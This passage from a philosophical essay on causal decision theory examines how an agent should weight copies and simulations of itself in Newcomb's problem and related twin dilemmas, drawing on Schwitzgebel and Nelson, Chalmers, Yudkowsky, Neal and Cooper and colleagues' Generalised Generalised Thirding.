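Counting only non-overlapping copies also conflicts with continuity. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine two alien brains that each have a million experiences of their own and share only one, the faint sound of a distant motor. These seem to be two subjects. If the aliens instead share a million experiences and differ only in that one sees a green dot and the other a red dot, they seem to be a single, slightly disunified subject. No whole number of subjects seems right for the cases in between.

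The table applies three rules to two 1,000-part machines that run the same program and would each still run it if any one part were removed. It leaves out systems that mix unshared parts from both machines.

| How much the machines share | Every system that runs the program | Most such systems with no part in common | Number of different parts, divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,002 | 2 | 2 |
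| Two parts | 2,002 | 2 | 1.998 |
| Three parts | 2,002 | 1 | 1.997 |
| Everything | 1,001 | 1 | 1 |

The middle rule drops from 2 to 1 at the third shared part. With two shared parts, each machine can lose a different one, leaving two working systems with no parts in common. With three, the systems still share at least one part after each machine loses one. Dividing the number of different parts by 1,000 avoids this jump and satisfies additivity and no double counting, but the result depends on how the machines are divided into parts. If they share 500 small parts that make up a tenth of each machine's mass, the total is 1.5 by number of parts and 1.9 by mass. Counting experiences instead would not avoid this problem, since Schwitzgebel and Nelson see no single right way to divide experience into pieces.

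They also doubt that one number is always enough. One of their examples is an artificial mind made of an orbiting computer and 200 robots, which might be anything from one subject to 201, depending on how closely its parts are connected. Calling it 101 subjects would suggest a crowd of 101 ordinary people. They suggest that a network or several numbers might describe it better, but an agent would need a further rule to turn that description into a credence.

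The four demands are logically consistent. Weighting copies by mass satisfies all of them as long as it is clear which matter belongs to a copy, although it also counts redundant hardware. But if a model gradually stops resembling the agent, it keeps its full weight until it no longer qualifies as a copy, and then its weight suddenly drops to zero. Multiplying mass by resemblance removes that drop, but the weight then depends on how we describe the resemblance.

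### Whether a rock could be the agent

A measure also needs a rule for which objects run the program. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of program that consists of a list of states and a rule for which state comes next. Chalmers (1996) explains the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* For an automaton that alternates between states A and B, the argument has four steps.

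1. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice.
2. Label its conditions during the seven successive minutes s1 to s7.
3. Say that the rock is in state a whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in state b whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6.
4. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.

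The same method works for any automaton of this kind. If the agent's mind were such an automaton, every rock would be a copy of the agent, and the predictor's computer would have no special status.

Chalmers replies that a system running a program must do more than pass through the right sequence of states once. It must do so reliably even if its surroundings change a little, and it must also have states for the parts of the program that this run never reaches. Chalmers then finds that these conditions are still too easy to meet. An object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it meets them for every automaton without inputs. If the object also keeps a record of its inputs, it implements every automaton that would give the same outputs. For example, suppose one program always prints zero, and another checks whether a number is prime and then prints zero anyway. A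 machine built to run the simple program would also count as running the complicated one.

To exclude such cases, Chalmers requires that the program's states have many components, that each component match a separate region of the object, and that the regions affect one another as the program specifies. Very few objects meet this condition for a complex program. But whether the predictor's model counts as a copy may then depend on events that never happen. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's objection that blocking a connection the system is not using could not plausibly remove its experience. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a limited time every open system passes through the states of a given run. A predictor needs only one run. If passing through the states is enough for experience, rocks count as copies; otherwise, cutting an unused wire could reduce a model's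 weight from 1 to 0.

Another difficulty, which Shagrir raises in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, is that a single system may implement several complex automata at once and so might have several minds. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* deals with one such case by excluding any computation that produces consciousness only because it simulates another conscious computation. Otherwise, we could count a single mind twice, once as itself and once as the program simulating it.

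A graded rule might do better than a strict one. The website Reducing Suffering accepts that any physical process can be interpreted as any mind, but gives more weight to simpler and more natural interpretations, so a rock would count for very little. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* gives a reason to discount the rock. By Putnam's method, a list of whole numbers also runs any program, because we can pair each number with a step, but the pairing only lists the steps of the computation. However, simplicity depends on the language of the description, as it does for UDASSA. Reducing Suffering also presents its weights as a choice about how much to care, which may be reasonable in ethics but gives an agent no evidence about which system it is.

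The number of copies also depends on how finely we describe the agent's program. If we describe it neuron by neuron, hardly anything runs it except the original and a very detailed simulation. Every philosophy student who has worked through the problem also runs it if we describe it only as "compare the two sums, think about the predictor, then choose".

### Infinitely many poor copies

If even very poor copies have some weight, their total weight may be enormous. *The Observer Class Hypothesis* (Garrett, 2011) describes a related difficulty in cosmology, the "measure problem". In a universe that expands forever, Boltzmann brains, which form by chance, may far outnumber brains that evolved. Most Boltzmann brains would resemble any given agent only slightly, if at all.

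Continuity suggests giving such a brain a small weight instead of none, and additivity then requires the agent to add these weights. If infinitely many brains each have a weight of a millionth, the total is infinite and the agent's credence in being the original falls to zero. The total can be infinite even if the weights shrink towards zero, as with 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

For the total weight to be finite, the weights must shrink faster than the copies multiply. Suppose the universe contains ten chance-formed copies with one mistaken memory, a hundred with two, a thousand with three, and so on. If each mistake halves a copy's weight, the groups' total weights are 5, 25, 125 and so on, and the sum is infinite. If each mistake divides the weight by 20, they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, the weight of one perfect copy. But the right discount then depends on how many poor copies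 the universe contains, which has nothing to do with how closely any of them resembles the agent. Ignoring all copies below some standard may make the sum finite, but it violates continuity. Weighting by description length also keeps the total finite, but exact duplicates may then have unequal weights.

An infinite universe may also contain infinitely many exact copies, and then the fraction that are models depends on the order in which we count them. Suppose infinitely many predictors each run one exact model of one original. If we list them as original, model, original, model and so on, half the entries are models. If we list them as original, original, model, original, original, model and so on, a third are models. Both lists include everyone exactly once. Order would not matter if the copies had positive weights with a finite sum, because rearranging such a sum never changes its total.

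Cosmologists usually count up to some cut-off, but the answer can depend on which one. Garrett notes that some reasonable-sounding assumptions imply that we live in the earliest civilization possible. A similar effect could occur with predictors. Suppose the number of Newcomb games doubles every hour, and each predictor runs its model an hour before the original chooses. At any given time, twice as many models as originals will have chosen. Counting up to that time gives the model a weight of 2, although each original has only one model.

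Infinities can also come up because one fact can be described in endlessly many ways. Garrett gives the example of "3 is prime" and "1 + 2 is prime", and proposes counting each distinct piece of information once. For exact copies of a mind, this rule would have the same effect as Unification.

### Splitting and merging

Computer programs can split into copies and merge again, so the number of copies may change while an agent is thinking. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this to describe a strange way to win the lottery. A person who runs as a computer program buys a ticket with a one in a billion chance of winning and suspends herself before the draw. If she wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of her, wakes them all for ten seconds, and merges them into one. If she loses, it wakes her without copying her. Additivity gives winning a weight of a trillion times a billionth,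 or 1,000, compared with about 1 for losing. So she should be 99.9% confident that she will wake up having won.

Yudkowsky sees a problem with every response. The person could accept that a little extra computing power can make her more likely to experience winning. Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that she should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. But anyone who has won at five seconds will still have won at fifteen, so the ordinary rules of probability don't allow her confidence to fall like this. She could deny that any future person is really her, but then she would have no selfish reason not to jump off a cliff. She could also deny that identical copies add weight. Yudkowsky replies that the copies could each see a slightly different detail and forget it before merging, so they would count separately for a while.

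Quantum mechanics avoids the problem, because splitting a quantum branch divides its measure and merging the pieces restores the total. Yudkowsky does not see how to write a similar rule for computers, where the number of processors can rise and fall. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* accepts that the total measure of conscious computations generally changes over time.

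One commenter on *The Anthropic Trilemma* argues that merging N people destroys N − 1 of them, so each contributes only 1/N of the person who remains. The chance of being the surviving winner then returns to one in a billion. A similar idea applies to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor runs an exact model in only one game out of 10,000 and otherwise ignores the agent. Thirding gives the model a weight of 0.0001, and two-boxing is better at the usual stakes. The agent should still take both boxes if the predictor splits the model into 1,000 copies while it deliberates, then keeps one copy's choice at random. The split raises the weight to 0.1, which alone would seem to favour one-boxing, but each copy has only a one in 1,000 chance of affecting the prize, and multiplying 0.1 by 0.001 gives 0.0001 again.

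The order in which copies appear may also matter. Miller and Turchin compare two cases. In the first, ten copies are made at once, and each has a one in ten chance of being you. In the second, each copy is made from the one before, and the last has a chance of only 1/1,024. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Anthropic Trilemma* discusses a man named Joe who is copied 99 times, halving his chance of being the original each time, until it is 0.5⁹⁹. A critic there replies that it is a mistake to multiply the halves.

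If repeated halving were right, an agent would need to know the history of the predictor's files. Suppose the predictor makes a chain of ten copies and uses the last as its model. The original keeps a credence of 1/2 and the model gets 1/1,024, so the model has a weight of 1/512, which is enough to favour one-boxing at the usual stakes. With one more copy in the chain, the weight falls to 1/1,024 and two-boxing is better, even though the final program is the same.

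### One model and one original

To choose between the boxes, an agent does not need a measure for every possible copy of itself. It only needs to know how the model's weight compares with the original's at the time of the choice. Let B be the combined weight of all other copies, whose choices have no effect on the boxes or on anything else the agent values. The causal advantage of one-boxing is then

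(w × M − K) / (1 + w + B).

A finite B, however large, changes only the size of the advantage, not which choice is better. With an exact model and a million bystanders of full weight, one-boxing is still better, though only by about a dollar. If B is infinite, the agent can decide what to do by assuming that it is either the original or the model.

Infinitely many predictors need not be a problem either. Each original can be paired with the model whose choice fills its box, which gives a ratio of one to one. This is still a choice about how to group the copies, but it has a good reason behind it, because no other model affects that original's money. Merging also does not cause the difficulty it causes in the lottery, because the agent has to act on its credence now and does not need to predict what it will experience afterwards.

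Overlap cancels only when the original and the model have similar hardware. If the original is a program on a 1,000-part machine and the predictor runs the model on an identical machine, each machine contains 1,001 overlapping systems, so the model's weight, which is the ratio of the two counts, is 1. For a brain and a chip, the ratio depends on whether we count neurons, transistors or something else.

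Any defects in the model also remain in the ratio. So measures that disagree about a crude model can lead to different choices when the transparent box holds $500,000, though they rarely do at the usual stakes.

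## Treating an imperfect predictor as a chance of exact copies

A crude model is hard to compare with the agent. Cooper and colleagues avoid the comparison by replacing the real predictor with an imaginary one that makes the same predictions with the same probabilities, but does so by sometimes running an exact copy of the agent. The agent then only has to count whole copies.

### A coin toss in place of a rough copy

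Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if the agent takes one box and 0.25 if it takes both. Cooper and colleagues redescribe it as a predictor that tosses a fair coin. On Heads it fills the box at random, and on Tails it follows the choice of an exact simulation of the agent. A one-boxer still finds the prize with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75, and a two-boxer with probability 0.25. The same redescription works for any accuracy R above ½ if the predictor simulates the agent with probability 2R − 1, which is 98% of the time at an accuracy of 0.99.

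The case now has the structure of Sleeping Beauty. On Heads only the original chooses, and on Tails both the original and the simulation do. The agent could be in any of three positions, each occurring in half of all games. Thirders treat the three as equally likely, which gives the credence of 1/3 mentioned earlier. Halfers keep the credence in Tails at 1/2 and divide it equally between the two choosers, which gives 1/4.

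At the usual stakes both rules favour one-boxing, but with $1,000 in the transparent box and a prize of only $3,000 they come apart. The causal advantage of one-boxing is

1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 = $333 by thirding, and

1/4 × $3,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $0 by halfing.

The halfer is indifferent, yet always taking one box wins $2,250 on average, compared with $1,750 for always taking both. If the prize falls to $2,500, the halfer takes both boxes and gives up $250 on average. The thirder switches to two boxes only when the prize falls below $2,000, which is also when two-boxing starts to earn more.

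Thirding gets the switch right because it averages the benefit over everyone who chooses. There are 1.5 choosers per game on average, so the $500 advantage of one-boxing as a policy averages about $333 per chooser. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general result of this kind in 1997. If everything that depends on the agent is an exact copy of it, the ex ante optimal policy, which has the best expected result before the problem begins, is always consistent with CDT with thirding.

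Halfing fits CDT less well. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* discusses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Rachael Briggs showed that a halfer accepts all the bets in this set only if she also follows CDT, since she then thinks she might choose differently at her other waking. The paper defends halfing and concludes that CDT is the wrong theory for Beauty, but anyone who wants to keep CDT can give up halfing instead.

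The exact simulation may not exist, though. A predictor that sorts people into categories could have the same two probabilities, provided the agent takes its own choice as evidence of its category. The method then gives the agent a credence of 1/3 in being a simulation, and one-boxing has a causal advantage of $332,667 at the usual stakes. Neal, as before, would take both boxes. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies, and they judge a policy by what adopting it would indicate about the predictions, whether or not adopting it causes them. A causal theorist who thinks credences should follow the evidence about what exists will find this backwards. The method is easier to accept when the predictor actually runs simulations and errs at random.

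### A twin who follows three runs

With several runs, one copy's choice may make a difference only some of the time. Cooper and colleagues show this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each can cooperate by refusing to testify against the other. Theodora takes a drug that stops her from forming new memories, then wakes twice and faces the choice each time. Dorothea loses 2 points by cooperating and gains 3 points if Theodora cooperates both times.

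Theodora reasons much as Dorothea does but is more indecisive. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This dependence function rises from 1/6 when Dorothea always defects to 5/6 when she always cooperates. The same probabilities would result if Theodora ran three independent simulations of Dorothea at each waking, copied what most of them did with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite.

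Three runs at each of two wakings make six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so thirding gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 in being simulated. If she is, her choice affects the majority only when the other two runs disagree, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). Cooperating then raises Theodora's chance of cooperating at that waking by 2/3. Even this is worth 3 points only if Theodora also cooperates at the other waking, with probability F(p). The causal advantage of cooperating is therefore

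(6/7) × 4 × F(p) × p(1 − p) − (1/7) × 2.

A policy is *ratifiable* if CDT still approves it when the agent expects to follow it. Dorothea has three ratifiable policies: cooperating with probability 0, about 0.36, or about 0.88. If she expects always to defect, no single run can change a majority, so cooperating would only lose the real Dorothea 2 points. At the other two probabilities the terms cancel, so she is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and CDT still approves of mixing.

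Dorothea's expected score is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². It is highest at p = 0.88, where it is 2.19 points, and lowest at p = 0.36, where it is 1.68. Always defecting and always cooperating both score 2.08, but CDT rejects always cooperating because all the runs would then agree and no single run could change the result.

CDT approves the worst available policy here because it considers a change to one choice at a time, with all the others held fixed. It therefore responds only to the slope of the expected score, which is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) proves that the policies CDT approves with thirding are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the expected score, where no small shift in policy brings a first-order improvement. Finding the best policy can be much harder. According to *Decision Making under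 Imperfect Recall* (2026), even telling whether some strategy reaches a target score, or all fall short by a fixed margin, is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a fast method for every case.

Dorothea would be unlikely to stay at 0.36. If she leaned slightly more towards cooperating, cooperation would gain a causal advantage and she would have reason to move up towards 0.88. If she leaned slightly the other way, she would slide down to 0.

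### A majority of three in Newcomb's problem

Neal considers a predictor that cannot simulate people perfectly, so it runs several simulations and predicts the majority choice. The runs could differ because the predictor adds random variation to represent whatever it failed to measure in the brain. Some simulated participants might then lose their train of thought at a crucial moment. Neal doesn't try to say what a person should do about that, and considers only people who deliberately choose at random.

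Suppose the original and three simulations each take one box with probability p, independently of one another. Most of the simulations take one box with probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and at the usual stakes the original wins $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p) on average. Neal finds that the best value of p is about 0.999833. A single stray run cannot change the majority, so the agent can afford to take both boxes about once in 6,000 games. The average gain over always taking one box is eight cents.

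The agent is three times as likely to be one of the simulations as to be the original. A simulation's choice matters only if the other two runs split, so the causal advantage of one-boxing is

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000.

Neal uses this to show that the best policy is ratifiable. It also makes always two-boxing ratifiable, which Neal does not mention. The table gives the causal advantage for an agent that expects to follow each policy.

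| Probability of one-boxing | Average winnings | Causal advantage of one-boxing | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | −$250 | Yes |
| 0.00017 | $999.92 | $0 | Yes |
| 0.5 | $500,500 | $374,750 | No |
| 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 | $0 | Yes |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | −$250 | No |

So CDT approves a policy that earns $1,000 and rejects one that earns $1 million. An agent that expects every run to take both boxes is 75% confident that it is a simulation, but it sees no point in taking one box because the other two simulated runs would outvote it.

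Neal checks that an agent that drifts slightly from the best policy has reason to return to it. The same is true of always two-boxing. An agent that expects to take one box with a probability below about 1 in 6,000 has reason to lower it to zero, while one that starts above that figure has reason to move to the best policy. The range that leads to two-boxing is narrow at these stakes, but someone who has long been sure of two-boxing might start within it. With $500,000 in the transparent box, the range extends to a probability of about 0.09. Randomising is also worth more at those stakes, since the best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 0.91, which earns $22,166 more than always one-boxing.

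A weight alone can't settle such a case. The three runs have a combined weight of 3, well above K/M at any normal stakes, but how much each run affects the prize depends on the agent's own policy, and the effect may be zero. With one exact run, by contrast, the simulation's choice always determines what goes in the box.

Neal also uses the eight cents to argue against some arguments for one-boxing, which treat the original and its simulations as a single person who must choose the same way every time. If they had to choose the same way, mixing could never beat both pure policies, but here it does. His conclusion seems right for runs that make their random choices separately.

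### Which predictors this method can rebuild

Cooper and colleagues prove exactly when a finite number of independent runs can reproduce a dependence function. The function must be a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts, and there must be a way to write it with no negative coefficients. The highest power is then a sufficient number of runs. Theodora's function seems to fail, because of the term −(4/3)p³. But p and 1 − p add up to one, so multiplying by their sum changes nothing, and the function becomes

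F(p) = (5/6)p³ + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (1/6)(1 − p)³.

Each term now corresponds to a number of cooperating runs, from three down to zero. Theodora's chance of defecting, 1 − F(p), also has this form, as the condition requires.

With only two acts, a polynomial qualifies if it is constant or if it never reaches 0 or 1 while the agent is mixing. Cooper and colleagues give 4p(1 − p) as one that fails. In Newcomb's problem, it would describe a predictor that always fills the box for an agent that tosses a fair coin and never fills it for one that always makes the same choice. No set of runs could achieve this, because a fair-coin agent's runs will sometimes all agree (once in 512 trials, if there are ten runs), and the predictor would then mistake it for an agent that never mixes.

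A dependence function F that is not a polynomial can still be approximated well if it is continuous. The imaginary predictor runs the agent N times, records how often it takes each act, and responds as if those frequencies were the agent's policy. If the agent cooperates in three of four runs, the predictor uses F(0.75). As N grows, the approximation gets arbitrarily close to F, and its best policies approach the best policies for the real problem.

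Cooper and colleagues apply this to a second version of the twins' dilemma. Dorothea now takes a medicine that makes her choose at random 20% of the time, and Theodora's chance of cooperating at each waking is the square root of 0.8p + 0.1. The best policy is always to cooperate. If each waking of Theodora involves N runs, the causal advantage of cooperating is about 0.8/(2N + 1) points, so for large enough N, always cooperating is the only policy permissible under CDT.

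But Dorothea's credence in being one of Theodora's runs is 2N/(2N + 1), or 95% with ten runs and 99.95% with a thousand. As more runs make the approximation more accurate, her credence approaches certainty, although nothing about Theodora has changed. Her credence therefore doesn't measure how closely Theodora resembles her. Her choice settles down because each run has less effect as the number of runs grows.

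Another weakness of approximation is that a sequence of functions can approach the true one while having more and more tiny ripples. Each ripple creates points where the slope is zero, and CDT may approve the policies there. Cooper and colleagues show that many poor policies are therefore limits of approved policies under some odd sequence of approximations. The best policies are limits of approved policies under every sequence.

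This method can't reproduce functions with jumps. Nozick's original problem has one, because the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the agent randomises at all. An agent that always one-boxes gets the million, but one that one-boxes with a probability of 0.999999 gets nothing from that box, and no fixed number of runs can reliably distinguish the two. Neal considers Nozick's rule unmotivated and mentions an alternative from Aaronson, in which the predictor fills the box with the same probability that the agent one-boxes, so a single exact run reproduces the rule.

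A predictor with access to the agent's program might not need repeated runs, since it could work out the probabilities directly. Cooper and colleagues consider letting the agent imagine its whole policy passing through the dependence function at once. They test this on the "adversarial offer" from *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). An agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes or take neither, and a predictor puts $3 in the box it expects the agent not to take.

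In the test version, the predictor is as accurate as four runs would be, and it leaves both boxes empty if the runs would disagree. The best policy is to buy a box about 5% of the time, choosing one roughly four times as often as the other. An agent can approve this policy if it thinks of itself as possibly one of four separate runs, but not if it imagines its whole policy passing through the function, because then it would rather switch entirely to the box it buys less often.

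### Runs that the predictor ignores

The agent's credence that it is being simulated also depends on which imaginary predictor it chooses. A predictor that always simulates the agent exactly but then fills the box wrongly a quarter of the time is as accurate as the coin-tossing one, but it gives a credence of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Extra runs that the predictor ignores also raise the credence, as the test of redescription showed, and enough of them bring it almost to 1. With the majority-of-three predictor, seven ignored runs raise it from 3/4 to 10/11.

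The approved policies stay the same because ignored runs, like other bystanders, change only the size of an advantage. Every advantage in the table shrinks to 4/11 of its former size and keeps its sign. Cooper and colleagues prove in general that, no matter how an agent represents the dependence by exact runs, an agent using thirding and CDT approves a policy exactly when no small shift away from it would improve the expected result.

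This doesn't hold for halfing. When the coin-tossing predictor offers a prize of $2,500, the halfer takes both boxes. If the predictor also runs a simulation on Heads but ignores what it does, there are two choosers whichever way the coin lands, and the halfer gives each of the four positions a credence of 1/4. The causal advantage of one-boxing then rises from −$125 to $125, so the halfer switches to one box because of a simulation that affects nothing. For the thirder, the advantage falls from $167 to $125, so the thirder still takes one box. Thirding therefore passes the test of redescription for decisions but not for credences, and halfing fails it for both.

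### Runs that move together

All these results assume that the runs randomise independently, so that, given the agent's policy, the outcome of one run carries no information about another. This assumption can easily fail on a computer, because most programs get their random numbers from a generator that starts from a stored number called a seed. Two runs with the same seed and inputs make the same "random" choices.

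Cooper and colleagues show the problem in a simpler adversarial offer, in which the predictor runs the agent once. If the run and the original randomise separately, the agent does best by choosing between the two boxes with equal probability. It finds the $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average. If the two always make the same choice, any box the agent buys is empty, so it does best to buy neither. But an agent following CDT can't settle on that policy. If it expects the run to buy neither box, it thinks each box has an even chance of holding $3, so it would rather buy one in case it is the original. It can settle on an even mixture of the two boxes, but because the run's choice always matches its own, it then loses $1 every time.

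The same problem can arise with the majority of three. Suppose the predictor repeats one exact run three times with the same seed to guard against hardware faults. The runs always agree, so no single run can change the majority. CDT then approves only two-boxing, which yields $1,000, although a single exact run would have given the agent a causal reason to take one box and win the million. The extra runs reverse the agent's choice without changing any prediction, whereas runs that the predictor ignores could not affect the choice.

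If the hardware were faulty, so that each run had an independent chance of recording the wrong choice, the other two runs would sometimes disagree, and the agent's own choice would sometimes matter. CDT would favour one-boxing again once that chance exceeded about 1 in 6,000. The agent would therefore have to consider how reliable the predictor's computers were, and would take both boxes if their error rate were below that threshold.

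A causal theorist could reply that three runs with the same seed together make only one choice. The runs would then count as a single copy with a weight of 1, and the advantage of one-boxing would return to $499,500. Under Bostrom's criterion, redundant gates likewise count as one copy if they merge their outputs after every operation. But if the three runs are on separate machines, they count as three minds under that criterion, so the agent would have to count choices instead of minds. The agent would also need a rule for runs that share a seed for only part of their deliberation.

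## Weights derived from how the prediction depends on the agent

An agent that models its predictor as a set of exact runs must choose how many to include, and for some predictors no finite number is enough. Cooper and colleagues therefore also propose a rule that uses no runs and instead derives a weight from how steeply the dependence function rises or falls. They call it Generalised Generalised Thirding, because they already used "Generalised Thirding" for thirding over any number of exact copies.

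### Matching the slope

CDT responds only to small shifts in the agent's policy, so an imaginary predictor has to match the real one only near the policy the agent expects to follow.

Cooper and colleagues first apply this idea to runs, using the version of the twins' dilemma in which medicine sometimes makes Dorothea choose at random and Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). If Dorothea expects always to cooperate, Theodora's probability is about 0.95, and it falls by about 0.0042 for each percentage point by which Dorothea becomes less likely to cooperate. One run per waking matches both figures if Theodora cooperates with probability 0.95 when the run cooperates and 0.53 when it defects. Dorothea then has a credence of 2/3 in being one of the two runs, and cooperating has a causal advantage of 4/15 of a point. If she expected to follow another policy, she would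 have to imagine a different kind of run. She treats her policy as evidence of what Theodora's runs are like, but not as their cause.

Generalised Generalised Thirding drops the runs as well. It applies to every *dependant*, meaning anything whose behaviour may vary with the agent's policy, such as a predictor or a twin. The original counts as one too. Each dependant has a weight w and a *transformation* τ, which gives what the dependant does if the agent is that dependant and performs a particular act. The two must satisfy

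F(π + ε(π′ − π)) = F(π) + ε × w × (τ(π′) − F(π)) + an error that shrinks faster than ε.

Here π is the policy the agent expects to follow, π′ is any other policy, and ε is a small fraction. The left-hand side is the dependant's behaviour after the agent moves a fraction ε of the way from π to π′. On the right-hand side, the dependant moves from its present behaviour towards the behaviour the transformation assigns to π′, and the weight is how fast it moves compared with the agent. If the agent moves 1% of the way towards always one-boxing, a predictor with a weight of 1/2 moves 0.5% of the way towards the behaviour assigned to that policy. A dependant that does not respond can have a weight of 0.

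With only two acts, the equation reduces to two simpler conditions. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box and F(p) the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box. Let t₁ and t₂ be the probabilities that it fills the box if the agent, being the predictor, takes one box or both. For any weight above zero,

p × t₁ + (1 − p) × t₂ = F(p), and

w × (t₁ − t₂) = the slope of F at p.

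The first condition requires the transformation to reproduce, on average, what the predictor does now. The second determines the product of the weight and the influence of the agent's act, but not either factor alone.

The agent's credence in being in a given situation s is then

w × n / (the sum of w × n over all situations),

where w is the weight of the dependant that acts in that situation and n is the expected number of times the situation arises. This is ordinary thirding, except that each dependant counts for its weight instead of for one. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor and the original each act once, so a weight of w for the predictor and 1 for the original gives the familiar credence of w/(1 + w).

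### A weight without resemblance

The equation doesn't refer to thoughts, memories or wiring. A table that sorts people into categories and a faithful simulation with a careless assistant can have the same weight if their predictions vary with the agent's policy in the same way. If a predictor is right 70% of the time, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, the slope is 0.4. A weight of 1 then gives one-boxing a causal advantage of $199,500, whatever method the predictor uses. A duplicate circuit that never changes an output doesn't change the dependence function, so it doesn't change which weights the rule allows.

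Cooper and colleagues suggest that identity may depend only on behaviour or function, but they also have a practical reason for ignoring inner resemblance. Suppose Dorothea wears red shoes and Theodora wears blue ones, so Dorothea can see which twin she is. If she gives weight only to beings with the same evidence as hers, Theodora gets none, and Dorothea should defect according to CDT. But the colour of her shoes doesn't affect how closely Theodora's choice follows hers. An agent that wants the best policy to be rational according to CDT must therefore give weight to whatever depends on the agent, even if the agent can see a difference between them.

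They also want to leave open how the dependence arises. For example, a predictor might run the agent several times with different observations, so that no single observation of the boxes corresponds to the agent's position in the scenario. An agent that could make any of several observations applies the rule to each one separately, holding the rest of its policy fixed.

Neal, by contrast, would take both boxes whenever the predictor doesn't simulate anyone. He similarly argues that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma should not cooperate, given the usual assumptions about their motives.

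### One predictor, many credences

The predictor that fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 for a one-boxer and 0.25 for a two-boxer has the dependence function F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. Its slope is 0.5 for every policy, so the weight times the influence must equal 0.5.

One solution is a weight of 1/2 with an exact transformation, in which the predictor does whatever the agent does. The agent's credence in being the predictor is then 1/3, and the causal advantage of one-boxing is

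1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 = $332,667.

Another solution is a weight of 1 with a noisy transformation, in which one-boxing only raises the chance of the prize from 0.25 to 0.75. The credence is then 1/2, and the advantage is

1/2 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $249,500.

The two versions give different probabilities that the agent is the predictor, but taking one box is better under both. Taking two boxes becomes better under both when the prize falls below twice the sure sum.

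The first solution satisfies the full equation only if the agent expects to take one box exactly half the time. For an agent that always takes one box, an exact transformation would have the predictor fill the box every time, but it does so only 75% of the time. The smallest weight that works for such an agent is 2/3. Cooper and colleagues overlook the same restriction in their example, where they give the medicated Dorothea a weight of 0.8 with an exact transformation. If she always cooperates, her smallest weight is 8/9. The correction slightly changes her credences but not which act is better.

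An agent can still have a credence of 1/3 at every policy by treating the predictor as two dependants, as with the coin-tossing predictor. One is a guesser that ignores the agent and has a weight of 0. The other is an exact simulator that has a weight of 1 but exists in only half of all games.

The table shows four solutions for the 75% predictor at the usual stakes.

| Weight of the predictor | Chance of a filled box if the agent is the predictor and takes one box, or both | Policy at which the solution works | Credence in being the predictor | Causal advantage of one-boxing |
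|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1, or 0 | One-boxing half the time | 0.33 | $332,667 |
| 2/3 | 0.75, or 0 | Always one-boxing | 0.4 | $299,400 |
| 1 | 0.75, or 0.25 | Any | 0.5 | $249,500 |
| 9 | 0.75, or 0.69 | Always one-boxing | 0.9 | $49,900 |

There is no largest weight, because an agent can be arbitrarily confident that it is the predictor as long as it thinks its act has correspondingly less influence in that case.

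The same freedom exists for exact copies. Any dependant that always follows the agent's policy, including the original, needs a weight of at least 1, but the agent may give it more. With a perfect predictor, equal weights of 1 give a credence of one half. Suppose the agent gives the original a weight of 9 and assumes that its act shifts what the original does by only a ninth as much. Its credence in being the model falls to 0.1, and the advantage of one-boxing falls from $499,500 to $99,900. The rule therefore permits the equal credences that Elga's principle of Indifference requires, but itself requires only that an exact copy get some credence.

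An agent could try to remove this freedom by always using the smallest permitted weight, with the original's weight fixed at 1. That makes the credence unique but very unstable. With Neal's majority-of-three predictor, if the agent expects always to take both boxes, the slope is zero and the smallest weight is 0. If the agent expects to take one box 1% of the time, the smallest weight is about 1.99. Its credence in being the predictor jumps from 0 to about 2/3, and the jump would be just as large at a probability of a millionth of 1%. At the usual stakes, the causal advantage of one-boxing also jumps, from −$1,000 at a probability of zero to about −$333 at a millionth of 1%, but it stays negative.

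A weight of 2 need not mean that there are two copies, either. Cooper and colleagues give the dependence function F(p) = 16p⁴/(1 + 16p⁴), which has a slope of 2 at p = 1/2, so the rule allows a weight of 2 with an exact transformation. If that weight counted copies, there would be two, each settling by itself what the dependant does, which is impossible if the copies can disagree. They prove that no set of runs averaging two or fewer can reproduce the function near p = 1/2.

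### Discounting twice

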